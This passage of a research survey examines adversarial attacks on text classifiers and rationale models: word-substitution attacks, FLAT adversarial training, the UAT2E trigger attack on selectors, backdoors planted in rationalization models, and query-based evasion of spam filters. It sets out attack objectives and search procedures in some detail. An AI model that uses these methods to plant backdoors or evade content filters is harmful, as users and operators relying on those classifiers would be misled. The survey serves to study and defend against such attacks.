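2. **Mask the top 20 words one at a time.** For each word, it measures the sensitivity s = 1 − cos(e, e′), where e is the vector for the whole text and e′ is the vector after masking that word. If masking the word has no effect, s is zero.
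3. **Classify the pattern.** A small recurrent network receives the importance and sensitivity scores in text order, with zeros for all other words, and decides whether someone has attacked the text.

The average sensitivity was 0.028 in attacked texts and 0.014 in unaltered ones. Tuck and Verma take this as evidence that altered words are disproportionately sensitive to masking. But when they masked randomly chosen words, the averages were 0.026 and 0.013, almost the same ratio. The attacked text as a whole therefore seems to be unstable, not the altered words specifically. This fits their explanation that attacked texts lie close to the boundary between two labels, where any small change has a large effect.

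Finding the altered words still helps the detector. Over 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, its accuracy averaged 88.5% when the gradient ranking chose the words and 77.5% when they were chosen at random. Two earlier detectors averaged 85.7% and 84.2%. The lowest accuracy with the gradient ranking was 75.5%, against BERT-Attack on IMDB reviews. Masking five words instead of 50 preserved over 98% of the performance.

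The detector transfers well between datasets but not always between attacks. When trained on an attack that introduces typos, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. Training it instead on TextFooler, which replaces words as BERT-Attack does, raised its BERT-Attack score to 0.839.

Half of the test texts had been attacked, which makes any detector's alarms more reliable than they would be if attacks were rare. If attackers had altered only one text in a hundred, and the detector made mistakes on 11.5% of both altered and unaltered texts, about 93% of its alarms would be false. Even a correct alarm doesn't supply the correct label. The attacks in these tests were also designed only to fool the classifier, not to evade the detector.

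### Giving synonyms equal importance

Adversarial training is meant to make the classifier itself harder to fool. Jin and colleagues trained BERT on clean reviews and on the altered ones that TextFooler had used to fool it. This raised its accuracy under attack on one-sentence film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%.

Chen and Ji argue that ordinary adversarial training corrects a model's outputs without correcting how it reaches them. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "jacquot's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot's tosca is a cure". An adversarially trained recurrent network labelled both versions positive, but according to a standard explanation tool, the most important word was "treat" in the original and "is" in the altered version. A model that relies on "is" may fail when the same substitute appears in another sentence.

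Their method, feature-level adversarial training (FLAT), combines adversarial training with the word-wise mask from VMASK and adds a penalty when a word and its substitute have different importance scores. Training minimises

L_clean + L_attacked + γ · L_imp

with

L_clean = E[ℓ(f(W ⊙ x), y)] − β · H(W | x)

L_attacked = E[ℓ(f(W′ ⊙ x′), y)] − β · H(W′ | x′)

L_imp = Σ |φ(xᵢ) − φ(x′ᵢ)|

Here x is an original text, x′ is its attacked version and y is the correct label. W and W′ are random masks for the two texts, f is the classifier and ℓ is the prediction loss. The importance score φ of a word is the probability that the mask keeps it. The last sum covers only the positions where the attacker replaced a word.

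L_clean is the VMASK objective with its sign reversed, since training now minimises it. L_attacked is the same objective computed on the attacked text, which keeps the original's label. L_imp grows with the gap between the scores of a word and its substitute. β sets the strength of the entropy term, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If every mask value is 1 and γ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

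In Chen and Ji's earlier example, the attacker replaces "fantastic" with "marvelous". To use invented numbers, training on clean texts might give "fantastic" a score of 0.9, "marvelous" 0.2 and "movie" 0.5. The classifier would then receive "fantastic" at nearly full strength in the original text. After the attack, it would receive "marvelous" at a fifth of its strength and "movie" at half, so it would rely on a neutral word and get the label wrong.

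For this pair, L_imp is |0.9 − 0.2| = 0.7. Lowering the score of "fantastic" or raising that of "marvelous" would reduce it. But lowering the score of "fantastic" makes the clean review harder to classify, which increases L_clean. Raising the score of "marvelous" also reduces L_attacked, once the classifier has learned that the word is positive. Training therefore tends to raise the score of "marvelous" towards that of "fantastic". If both words end up at 0.85, L_imp is zero and the classifier receives a strong opinion word from either version of the review.

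The penalty equalises how much of each word gets through, whatever the words mean, so it would also be zero if "fantastic" and "dreadful" both scored 0.85. The classifier has to learn from labelled attacked texts that "marvelous" is positive, so the method needs L_attacked as well as L_imp.

FLAT also needs good substitutes, because any the attack program picks with the wrong meaning become part of the training data. Few readers would accept "a cure" as a synonym for "a treat", yet FLAT trains the model to predict the same label with either one and to give them similar importance.

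Chen and Ji first train a model on clean texts, then attack it and train it on both the original and attacked texts. They repeat the attack on the updated model three to five times, so that later rounds contain examples the model has not yet learned to resist. The ordinary adversarially trained models they compare against went through the same number of rounds.

### How much FLAT helps

Each cell of the table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the base model, the adversarially trained model and FLAT under TextFooler, in that order. SST2 consists of one-sentence film reviews. LSTM is a recurrent network, and DeBERTa is a later network of the same general type as BERT.

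| Network | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.1 / 12.4 / 17.8 | 0.2 / 29.2 / 31.4 |
| CNN | 2.0 / 2.5 / 37.1 | 3.7 / 16.0 / 32.6 |
| BERT | 4.7 / 5.6 / 12.4 | 3.8 / 23.3 / 28.4 |
| DeBERTa | 5.2 / 8.0 / 11.6 | 2.8 / 8.4 / 24.6 |

FLAT also did best on two other tasks, classifying news topics and question types. When Chen and Ji trained and tested with PWWS instead, FLAT did best in every combination. It hardly reduced clean accuracy. For BERT on SST2, clean accuracy was 91.3% for the base model and 91.5% with FLAT.

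The gain varies widely. Across the 16 combinations of network and task, FLAT's median advantage over ordinary adversarial training was 6.4 points under TextFooler and 2.7 points under PWWS. The CNN on SST2 gained 34.5 points, while BERT on news topics gained 1.6. Chen and Ji ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of the extremes.

Even the improved models remain easy to fool. With FLAT, BERT mislabelled about 8% of clean SST2 reviews and 88% of attacked ones.

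A defence might work only against the attack used in training. To check this, Chen and Ji tested the SST2 models trained on TextFooler examples against PWWS and five other attacks. Of the five, Gene and IGA use genetic algorithms to evolve combinations of replacements. PSO chooses replacements using a database of word meanings, while CLARE and BAE use a language model to find words that fit the context.

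| Network | Base | Adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14.5 | 17.3 | 21.7 |
| CNN | 13.4 | 12.2 | 36.7 |
| BERT | 16.0 | 17.1 | 19.9 |
| DeBERTa | 18.2 | 19.5 | 26.2 |

These are averages over the six attacks. FLAT had the highest accuracy in all 24 comparisons, while the CNN did slightly worse with ordinary adversarial training than with no defence. CLARE, the strongest attack against the base models, still reduced accuracy to 5.3% for the FLAT version of BERT and 1.4% for the FLAT version of DeBERTa. It chooses replacements that fit the context but need not be synonyms of the original words. None of the six was an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of FLAT.

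FLAT also made explanations more stable. Chen and Ji compared the importance rankings of words before and after an attack, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For BERT on SST2 under TextFooler, the correlation was 0.35 for the base model and 0.44 with FLAT. Adversarial training made the outputs slightly more robust, but its correlation was only 0.33.

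### What selection contributes by itself

FLAT combines word selection with other changes, so its success doesn't show that selection makes a classifier robust. Chen and Ji separated the components for the LSTM on SST2 by setting β, γ or both to zero. They trained all four versions, including the full model, on adversarial examples.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
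| Neither term | 84.40% | 8.35% |
| Word selection alone | 83.96% | 9.99% |
| Synonym penalty alone | 84.34% | 8.18% |
| Both terms | 84.79% | 17.76% |

Selection alone raised accuracy under attack by 1.64 points, and the synonym penalty alone lowered it by 0.17. Together they added 9.41 points, so most of the gain required both.

The reason lies in the mask scores. Without the entropy term, every score stayed close to 1, so synonyms already had nearly equal scores and the penalty had nothing to correct. With the entropy term but no penalty, the model learned that some words matter more than others, but it gave some synonyms very different scores. An attacker could then swap a word with a high score for a synonym with a low one, as in the example of "fantastic" and "marvelous". The penalty reduces this weakness, which word selection creates, by bringing the scores of synonyms closer together.

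This is the most direct evidence available on substitution for the security argument. Learning which words matter did little to protect the model until training also made it treat those words and their substitutes alike. That protection depends on how the selector responds to new words, and none of the four premises ensures the right response once the attacker edits the kept words.

The experiment covers only one network on one dataset, and the gain from selection alone is about 30 of the 1,821 test sentences. The baseline is also uncertain. With both terms removed, all mask values stay near 1, so FLAT should behave like ordinary adversarial training. But it reached 8.35%, while the adversarially trained LSTM in the main comparison reached 12.36%. Against the higher figure, selection alone would have reduced robustness by 2.4 points and the full method would have added 5.4. The two baselines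 are nearly equivalent models but differ by four points, which suggests that the effect of selection alone is too small to distinguish from chance. The 7.8-point gain from adding the penalty to selection is more secure.

Giving similar words equal scores is not enough to make a model robust either. In a pilot experiment, Chen and Ji divided the vocabulary into 10 to 50 groups by similarity and gave all the words in a group the same mask value. A CNN trained this way on news topics was about 91% accurate on clean text but only 1.2–1.9% accurate under TextFooler. The test was crude, because even 50 groups for a vocabulary of 21,821 words average over 400 words each, far more than any set of synonyms. The model also wasn't trained on attacked texts, which FLAT uses to teach the classifier what the substitutes mean.

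Chen and Ji's data allow another check on premise 2. For the LSTM trained with FLAT, they compared each word's importance score with how often TextFooler had replaced that word. They write that frequently replaced words have high scores, but the correlation was only 0.087. A single score per word is evidently a poor guide to which words an attack will replace. TextFooler ranks words separately for each text, and a word that is decisive in one review may be irrelevant in another.

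### Rationales as a second output

*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also combines rationales with adversarial training. Its model, AT-BMC, uses one BERT encoder for both tasks. A classification head predicts the label from the whole text, and a second component then marks the rationale using the text and the predicted label. As in Brinner and Zarrieß's model, the rationale doesn't restrict the classifier's input, so the security argument doesn't apply.

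AT-BMC trains on two kinds of altered input. The first replaces names, places or numbers in the reviews, or expands or shortens names, without changing the human rationale. The second leaves the text alone and shifts the word vectors slightly in a direction that increases the loss. The classifier learns to give the correct label anyway, with probabilities similar to those for the original vectors. Another loss term, the boundary match constraint, trains the model to pair the first word of each rationale passage with its last.

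Li and colleagues attacked 100 film reviews with TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, which mixes word replacements with misspellings. They compared AT-BMC with a plain BERT classifier and with an earlier model by Pruthi and colleagues that also learns labels and rationales together. The table shows how many reviews each model still labelled correctly.

| Attack | Plain BERT | Earlier joint model | AT-BMC |
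|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1 | 9 | 22 |
| TextBugger | 9 | 31 | 38 |
| PWWS | 3 | 4 | 38 |

They emphasise the attack success rate, which under PWWS was 96.7% for plain BERT and 26.9% for AT-BMC. That comparison is doubtful. If an attack succeeds on 26.9% of the correctly labelled reviews and leaves 38 correct, the model must have labelled only 52 correctly before the attack. The TextFooler figures also imply 52. The same calculation for plain BERT gives 90 out of 100, in line with its reported accuracy, but AT-BMC's clean accuracy on the full test set was 94.0%. Li and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Accuracy under attack doesn't depend on the starting number in the same way, and by that measure AT-BMC was still clearly ahead.

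They credit adversarial training for the improvement, which is plausible but untested. When they removed components one at a time, they measured clean accuracy and overlap with human rationales but did not repeat the attacks. Removing both kinds of adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.1% and rationale overlap from 50.6 to 47.7. Removing the boundary constraint lowered overlap to 47.4. These drops support their conclusion that training for robustness can improve rationales, but the security argument depends on the reverse, that rationales improve robustness.

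The earlier joint model learned rationales without AT-BMC's adversarial training, and it labelled 22 more reviews correctly than plain BERT under TextBugger, eight more under TextFooler and one more under PWWS. Learning to mark evidence may therefore have helped against some attacks, although the joint model and BERT also differ in other ways. Both classify from the full text, so any benefit could not have come from hiding words from the predictor.

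## Attacks on the selector

Premise 3 of the security argument requires the selector to keep the same words after the attacker has edited the text. Tests in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* showed that even harmless synonym swaps often violate this premise, and an attacker can also violate it on purpose.

A contextual selector processes everything the attacker has written, so it can be misled like any other neural text classifier. Gumbel-softmax and SPECTRA's squared term give the selector a usable gradient for training, and an attacker with access to the model can use that gradient to find the inserted words that would change the mask the most.

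### Changing the rationale without changing the label

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, built an attack of this kind called UAT2E. It changes the rationale but not the label, so that people stop trusting a model whose predictions are still right. (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who trained selectors to drop inserted sentences, are a different group.)

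UAT2E searches for a trigger, a fixed set of 25 tokens that it can insert into any text in a dataset. The tokens go in groups of five at the start, at the end and at three places in between. In the targeted version, the search minimises

E[MSE(m′, m\*) + β · CE(ŷ′, ŷ)]

Here m′ is the selector's mask for the attacked text, and m\* is the mask the attacker wants, with a 1 for every trigger token and a 0 for every original word. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two. The second term, with β set to 0.9, is a cross-entropy loss that penalises any change from the original prediction ŷ. A perfect attack would produce a rationale containing only the attacker's words and leave the label unchanged. The untargeted version instead pushes the mask as far as possible from the original one, so that the selector drops the words it had kept.

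The search starts with 25 copies of one filler token. For each position, it uses the gradient to pick 15 candidate words, tries them all, and keeps whichever lowers the loss most. It repeats this for up to 100 rounds. The attacker needs full access to the trained model but doesn't interfere with its training.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues attacked five kinds of selector, including Lei and colleagues' design, the information-bottleneck selector and SPECTRA. They used film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC, beer reviews (for appearance) and hotel reviews (for location). Combining these with two types of network, training with and without human rationales, and two versions of the attack gave 200 tests. They measured the rationales only on texts whose predicted label had not changed.

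All five selectors tended to drop the words they had originally selected and select trigger tokens or meaningless words instead. The most detailed figures are for SPECTRA on the beer reviews, and they use hand-written sentences like Chen and colleagues' remark about tea for comparison.

| | UAT2E | Hand-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 91.7 → 91.1 | 91.1 → 76.9 |
| Overlap with human rationales | 38.6 → 26.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 |
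| Attack tokens kept | 51.1% | 14.9% |
| Originally kept words still kept | 58.5% | 83.3% |

The hand-written sentences changed many labels but barely changed the rationales, while UAT2E did the reverse. Testing only the labels or only the rationales can therefore miss an attack's effect on the other.

The beer reviews average 143 tokens, and annotators marked about 18% of them. If SPECTRA selected a similar share, its original rationale would have about 26 tokens. After the attack, the rationale shown to a user would contain about 15 of those tokens and 13 of the attacker's 25, so nearly half of it would come from the attacker.

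The replacement words were often useless as evidence. Lei and colleagues' selector shifted towards commas, full stops and other meaningless tokens in 57.0% of the affected beer reviews, and another selector shifted towards text unrelated to the beer's appearance in 48.1%. Zhang, Kong and colleagues conclude that the triggers expose faults the selectors already had.

### What did not help

Under attack, BERT selectors lost more points of overlap with human rationales than selectors built on a small recurrent network, but they started higher and lost a smaller fraction of their original score. Whether BERT is more vulnerable therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in absolute or relative terms.

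Training selectors on human rationales did not prevent the damage either. They kept words inside the human rationale more reliably than other words, but they still selected triggers and dropped some of the evidence. Zhang, Kong and colleagues suggest that a better selector also gives the attacker a more accurate gradient.

They also tried adversarial training for Lei and colleagues' design on film reviews and MultiRC, but it did not significantly improve the rationales under attack. With a recurrent network on film reviews, the damage was worse than before. This is a weak test of adversarial training because the training examples came from the AT-BMC study, which altered names, places and numbers, so the selector was not trained to reject inserted triggers. Augmented rationale training, which penalises a selector for keeping foreign text, would suit this attack better.

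Keeping a model's parameters secret only partly protects it. Triggers found on one BERT model still affected the other four, though they damaged the rationales slightly less and the models kept fewer trigger tokens.

The triggers are easy to notice, though. One group in the hotel reviews reads "time this same the the", and UAT2E does not optimize for fluency. A filter that removes improbable word sequences might stop much of the attack, at least until the attacker added fluency to the objective.

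The experiments show that an attacker can break premise 3 almost at will. Because the attack penalises wrong labels, they also do not measure how often the predictor errs when someone moves the selection to fool it. Replacing the penalty with a reward for wrong labels would test that directly.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues recommend that researchers attack both the label and the rationale when they evaluate a selector, and develop defences that keep attacks from making it choose meaningless or irrelevant words. They also call for shared benchmarks and better measures. Besides overlap with human rationales, they measure how much of the original selection survives an attack, because the overlap can stay the same when a selector swaps one set of wrong words for another.

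### When a user trusts the displayed words

A moderator who checks a classifier's labels by looking only at the highlighted words may overrule a correct label after an attack like UAT2E, because the highlighted words may be "time" and "the". Accepting a wrong label is more dangerous. In Chen and colleagues' hotel example, the inserted word "filthy" seemed to strongly support the wrong label. Seeing the word in its sentence would have exposed the mistake, so an interface should highlight the rationale within the full text.

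A selector's choices may encode the label even without an attacker. *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) describes a selector that keeps the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one.

Hu and Yu tested whether training can repair such a selector by starting from deliberately broken ones. On reviews of how beer feels in the mouth, one model based on Lei and colleagues' design reached 85.9% accuracy even though its overlap with human rationales was 0.2 out of 100.

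Their remedy is to train a full-text model alongside the selector and use its word weights, with random noise added, to guide the selection. The noise makes it harder for the selector to encode the label in the positions it chooses. In the same test, the guided model reached 87.5% accuracy and an overlap of 61.5. But when the initial selector was more severely broken, overlap fell to 1.1 even with guidance, while accuracy was still 82.6%.

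### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model labels ordinary texts as usual but gives any text containing the attacker's trigger the label the attacker chose. In *Backdooring Rationalization* (2026), Kong, Jiang and colleagues imagine a developer who publishes such a model for others to download. In their example, adding the word "return" to a negative film review makes the model label it positive.

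Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the training texts and giving those texts the label they want. This is not enough when the model has a selector, because the predictor can't learn to associate the trigger with the label until the selector keeps it, and training doesn't reward the selector for keeping the trigger until the predictor has learned to use it. This circular dependence, which normally makes joint training difficult for the defender, probably makes the attack harder too.

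Kong and colleagues compared two existing backdoor attacks with one designed for selectors. The table shows how often (in %) recurrent networks with no defence gave the attacker's label to texts containing a trigger.

| Task and trigger | Clean model | Two existing attacks | Attack designed for selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, words | 7.6 | 47.1 and 61.2 | 100 |
| FEVER, sentence | 26.9 | 51.4 and 61.8 | 100 |
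| MultiRC, words | 64.2 | 84.0 and 89.1 | 100 |
| MultiRC, sentence | 75.0 | 87.9 and 91.1 | 100 |

Kong and colleagues say that existing attacks fail because the selector filters out the trigger. The results on FEVER give this some support, since backdoors in other kinds of model usually succeed far more often. But an attack that works about half the time is still a serious threat, and it is more accurate to say that the attacks were weakened than that they failed.

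The results on MultiRC are harder to interpret. The clean model was only about 60% accurate on clean texts, and it already gave the attacker's label to 64–75% of the texts with a trigger. The existing attacks raised that share by 13 to 25 points, so their high success rates mostly reflect the clean model's behavior.

The new attack trains the selector to treat the trigger as evidence and the predictor to output the attacker's label. It also searches for a trigger that suits the dataset. On FEVER, randomly chosen triggers still succeeded 67% of the time when they were words and 89% when they were a sentence, which suggests that much of the gain came from training the selector.

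On clean texts, the compromised models were slightly more accurate than the clean models in two of the four settings and almost as accurate in the other two. Their rationales also overlapped with human rationales about as much as the clean models' did, so a buyer who inspected ordinary predictions would find nothing wrong. A text with the trigger might reveal more, because the attack makes the selector keep the trigger, which should then appear in the displayed rationale.

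Kong and colleagues tried four defences, including removing improbable words and training on texts with triggers, but the new attack still succeeded 83–100% of the time. The selector had protected against the older attacks only because the attacker had not trained it to keep the trigger, so someone who controls training can remove that protection.

### Correlations that the model creates

A jointly trained selector can go wrong even when no one tampers with the training and the data contain no misleading patterns. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* traces this to how the selector chooses the predictor's training data. Two variables that are unrelated in the full dataset can be related in the part the selector passes on.

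In a hypothetical set of 100 positive and 100 negative beer reviews, every review contains full stops, so the presence of a full stop gives no information about the label. The selector, however, happens to keep a full stop slightly more often in positive reviews.

| Stage | Positive reviews with a full stop kept | Negative reviews with a full stop kept | Chance that a kept full stop means "positive" |
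|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Early in training | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Later in training | 95 | 5 | 95% |

The predictor receives only what the selector kept, so early in training it learns that a full stop is weak evidence for a positive label. The selector then gets a lower loss by keeping full stops in positive reviews and dropping them in negative ones. The pattern strengthens until the model labels most reviews correctly from a punctuation mark. In a real example from the paper, described there as cherry-picked, the model correctly labelled a beer review positive from a rationale consisting of one full stop.

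A selector's choices also settle quickly. *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a selector's choices changed between consecutive training steps. After about 100 passes through the data, only about 4% of the selection still changed, roughly two words in a 256-word review. By then the predictor is well trained on the current choices but poorly trained on all others, so the selector gets misleading feedback about better rationales. *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (2025) calls a similar failure "mode collapse", in which the predictor is right but the selector keeps producing the same poor patterns.

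*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports an experiment on reviews of beer aroma as evidence that a predictor can learn from meaningless words. The selector learned only to keep about 10% of each text, without any feedback about the labels. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training set. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which the paper cites as a sign that they contained little sentiment.

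The experiment is less conclusive than it looks. Parvez and colleagues found that a classifier trained on whole texts often does badly on fragments, so 58% may understate how much sentiment was left. The predictor trained on fragments did not do well on new reviews, so it had mostly memorised coincidences in the training set. The experiment therefore shows how readily a predictor fits noise, but it doesn't show a selector helping to create a code, since this selector had no incentive to.

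### Exposing and correcting the code

A better test uses a third network, which the paper calls the attacker. Like the selector, it picks words from a text and passes them to the predictor, but it picks them to make the predictor give the wrong label. It doesn't edit the text, so its output is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

A high attack success rate suggests that the predictor depends on patterns found in both classes. For example, if the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select one from any negative review and get a positive label. The attacker has fewer options if the predictor relies on phrases such as "beautiful colour", because most negative reviews contain nothing similar. Reviews with mixed opinions complicate this interpretation, since a review that criticises a beer's appearance may praise its taste, and the attacker can select the praise.

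On three beer tasks, the attacker's success rate against Lei and colleagues' design was "remarkably high", in the paper's words. The remedy trains the predictor to give each label a 50% probability whenever it receives the attacker's selection. This reduced the success rate to around 50%, about what random guessing would give with two labels.

One might worry that the remedy would also teach the predictor to ignore real evidence. The paper addresses this with a short calculation. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector keeps some phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker picks it. Training then moves the predictor's probability of "positive" for that phrase towards

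1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

This probability is at least 0.75 whenever the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The selector would give up its code because real evidence now gives it a lower loss than punctuation does. For a full stop, which the attacker can find in every negative review, P₁ and P₂ could both be 1, so the probability is 0.75. For a phrase with P₁ = 0.5 and P₂ = 0.05, it is about 0.95.

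The remedy raised overlap with human rationales in all nine beer settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points, without lowering accuracy in any of them. On hotel service, overlap rose from 33.5 to 47.1. Each text result comes from a single training run, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. The paper did not test the repaired models on altered texts. Removing a code based on punctuation should leave one less fault for triggers like UAT2E's to exploit, but nobody has measured this effect.

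### Which selectors are exposed

These studies tested contextual selectors. What would happen to a word-wise mask follows mostly from its definition.

| Type of model | Can inserted text change which original words it keeps? | Can an attacker plant a backdoor? | Can it signal the label by keeping a word in some texts only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual selector with a hard mask | Yes | Yes | Yes |
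| Hard word-wise mask | No | Yes | No |
| Soft word-wise mask, such as VMASK | No, each word keeps its weight | Yes | No |
| Rationale as a second output, such as AT-BMC | Yes | Yes, without having to fool a selector | It has no need to, since the classifier uses the full text |

A word-wise mask is immune to the untargeted version of UAT2E. It also can't use the full-stop code, because it must keep full stops in all reviews or in none.

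It is still vulnerable to the other attacks. A trigger made of words that the mask keeps will appear in the rationale and reach the predictor, as "horrible" does in the sentence about tea. An interface that displays only the highest-scoring words also has the weakness of a fixed budget, since inserted words can push the real evidence off the screen.

Backdoors also remain possible, since an attacker who controls training can give the trigger word a mask value of 1 and teach the predictor to respond to it. A word-wise mask has one value for each word in the vocabulary, so a defender can look through the words that the model keeps for strange ones. That would expose a nonsense trigger, but not an unusual combination of ordinary opinion words, because the rule for the combination would be inside the predictor.

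## Why relying on fewer words can make evasion easier

Even if a selector drops every filler word and no edit can mislead it, the predictor must still decide from the words that remain. With fewer words, each one usually counts for more, so an attacker who can change them may need fewer changes. Spam-filter researchers raised this objection before neural selectors existed. They mostly studied linear classifiers, where each word's contribution is easy to calculate.

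A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In a spam filter, each feature is usually a word, with a value of 1 if the message contains it and 0 if it doesn't. If the total is above zero, the filter labels the message spam. The spammer wants to bring the total down to zero without spoiling the message.

### Three filters with the same score

Suppose that three filters all give a message a score of 2:

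- **F**, for full text, uses two strong words worth 1 each and twenty filler words. The fillers now add up to zero, but the attacker can reword each of them so that it contributes −0.1.
- **S**, for short, uses only the two strong words.
- **E**, for even, uses ten words worth 0.2 each and ignores the fillers.

The attacker can either reword all the fillers or neutralise two words by deleting them or replacing them with words that have no weight.

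| | F | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All twenty fillers reworded | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The two heaviest words neutralised | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

Rewording the fillers defeats F but does not affect S or E. The security argument concerns this case, and is right about it. Neutralising two words defeats both F and S but lowers E's score by only 0.4. The attacker has to neutralise all ten of E's words to bring its score down to zero.

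S is never easier to fool than F. It uses F's two strong words at the same weights and ignores the fillers, so selection does no harm in that case. Selection does harm when it turns a model like E into one like S, which can easily happen. If ten words tend to appear together in spam, two of them may predict the label almost as well as all ten. A penalty on long rationales then favours dropping the other eight, and training raises the weights of the two that are left. Accuracy on ordinary messages barely changes, but the attacker now has to change two words instead of ten. The number of possible inputs falls with every dropped word, so counting them does not reveal this weakness.

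### Dual norms

The same comparison works for any linear classifier. Write the score as f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and b is a constant. If the attacker changes each feature by δᵢ, the score changes by Σ wᵢδᵢ, and two inequalities limit the damage:

|Σ wᵢδᵢ| ≤ max|δᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ|

|Σ wᵢδᵢ| ≤ Σ|δᵢ| · max|wᵢ|

If the attacker can change every feature but each one only slightly, the sum of the absolute weights limits how far the attacker can move the classifier's score. The best attack shifts every feature as far as allowed in the harmful direction. If the attacker instead has a fixed total amount of change, the largest absolute weight sets the limit, and the best attack puts all the change into that one feature. In each case, the measure of the changes and the measure of the weights are dual norms.

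Dividing the score by the relevant measure of the weights gives the smallest attack that could bring it to zero. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, call this the certified radius, because no smaller attack can change the label. For the three filters, with a weight of 0.1 for each of F's fillers, it works out as follows:

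| | F | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Radius if every feature can change a little | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Radius if only the total change counts | 2 | 2 | 10 |

When the features are words, the attacker can't direct every change at one feature, because a word can be removed only once. If the attacker neutralises k words, the score falls by at most the sum of the k largest weights. For two words, this limit is 2 for F and S and 0.4 for E, as in the first table.

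The spammer doesn't need to know the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied attackers who can only submit messages and learn whether the filter blocks them. Their attacker starts from a legitimate message that gets through and makes it more like the spam. At each step, the attacker undoes an unnecessary difference or replaces two differences with one. They proved that this finds a version of the spam that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of queries. They also tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and concluded that such attacks are practical.

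The right defence therefore depends on the attack. Dropping weak features is optimal in at least one setting where the attacker can change every feature slightly. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the best linear classifier against such attacks when the classes differ only in their feature averages. Each feature's weight is its average minus the most the attacker can change it, or zero if nothing is left. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, a feature with an average of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with an average of 0.05 gets zero because the attacker can shift it by more than its average.

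Keeping the largest weight small protects a linear classifier against a few large changes to its input. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, apply the result from optimisation theory that training against the worst changes within a fixed total is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the largest weight. This penalty evens out the weights and leaves hardly any at zero. The usual method for selecting features instead penalises the sum of the weights, which protects against small changes to every feature.

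### Small changes to images

Steunou and colleagues used images to test the case that favours sparse models. They used principal component analysis to compress each image into 100 to 200 numbers, each a weighted combination of pixels, and classified those numbers with a small neural network. The ordinary version of this analysis uses all the pixels in every combination, while the sparse version keeps only about 5% of the weights in each. The two versions were about equally accurate on clean images.

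On handwritten digits, a one-step attack that could shift every pixel by 0.1 cut the ordinary version's accuracy to below 80%, while the sparse version stayed above 95%. With a shift of 0.2, the sparse version was still about 70% accurate and the ordinary one was close to random guessing. The sparse version's advantage was smaller when the attack's overall Euclidean size was limited instead, and on digits it appeared only for larger attacks.

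Whether sparsity helps depends on the type of attack. Suppose a combination of pixels has a Euclidean length of 1, so its squared weights add up to 1. If it spreads its weight evenly over all 784 pixels, each weight is 1/28 and the weights add up to 28. If it uses only 39 pixels equally, each weight is about 0.16 and they add up to about 6.2. Small shifts to every pixel therefore move the sparse combination less than a quarter as far as the dense one, but a change to one of the pixels it uses moves it about four and a half times as far. Both combinations have the same Euclidean length, so sparsity alone does not help against an attack with a Euclidean limit.

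Steunou and colleagues didn't test an attack that changes only a few pixels, where this calculation predicts sparsity would hurt. Their classifier also doesn't select pixels the way a rationale selects words, because its 200 combinations of 39 pixels each could together cover the whole image ten times.

### Which attacks on text make large changes

Substitution attacks such as TextFooler make a few large changes, since each replacement can remove everything the old word contributed. A typo has the same effect in a linear filter, because "che4p" does not match the feature "cheap". Demontis and colleagues treat a few large changes as the normal case for text, where the attacker usually wants to change as few words as possible.

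An inserted sentence can also cause a large change if it contains one strong word, like "filthy" in the hotel reviews. The size of the change depends on the largest weight among the words the attacker can add.

Spammers often pad messages with words that are common in legitimate mail, and they need many of them if each lowers the score only slightly. This kind of padding is much closer to the attack on F's fillers, and a filter that gives weak words no weight is immune to it. Rewording all of a text's filler is similar. The small shifts in word vectors that some researchers use in adversarial training match the mathematics best, but no actual edit produces them.

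Demontis and colleagues tested attacks that make a few large changes on a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They kept the 200 most informative words and trained support vector machines, a common kind of linear classifier, with different penalties on the weights. The attacker knew all the weights and could add or remove a growing number of words. The classifier with the penalty on its largest weight held up best, both on the emails and in a similar test on malicious PDF files. On images of digits, it also did well against attacks that changed a few pixels heavily, but the standard classifier did better against attacks that changed many pixels slightly.

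They also tried a compromise that penalises a mixture of the sum of the weights and the largest weight. The resulting classifier used far fewer features than the most secure one but was somewhat less secure. A designer who wants a readable model could use a penalty like this to choose how much security to trade for a shorter list of words.

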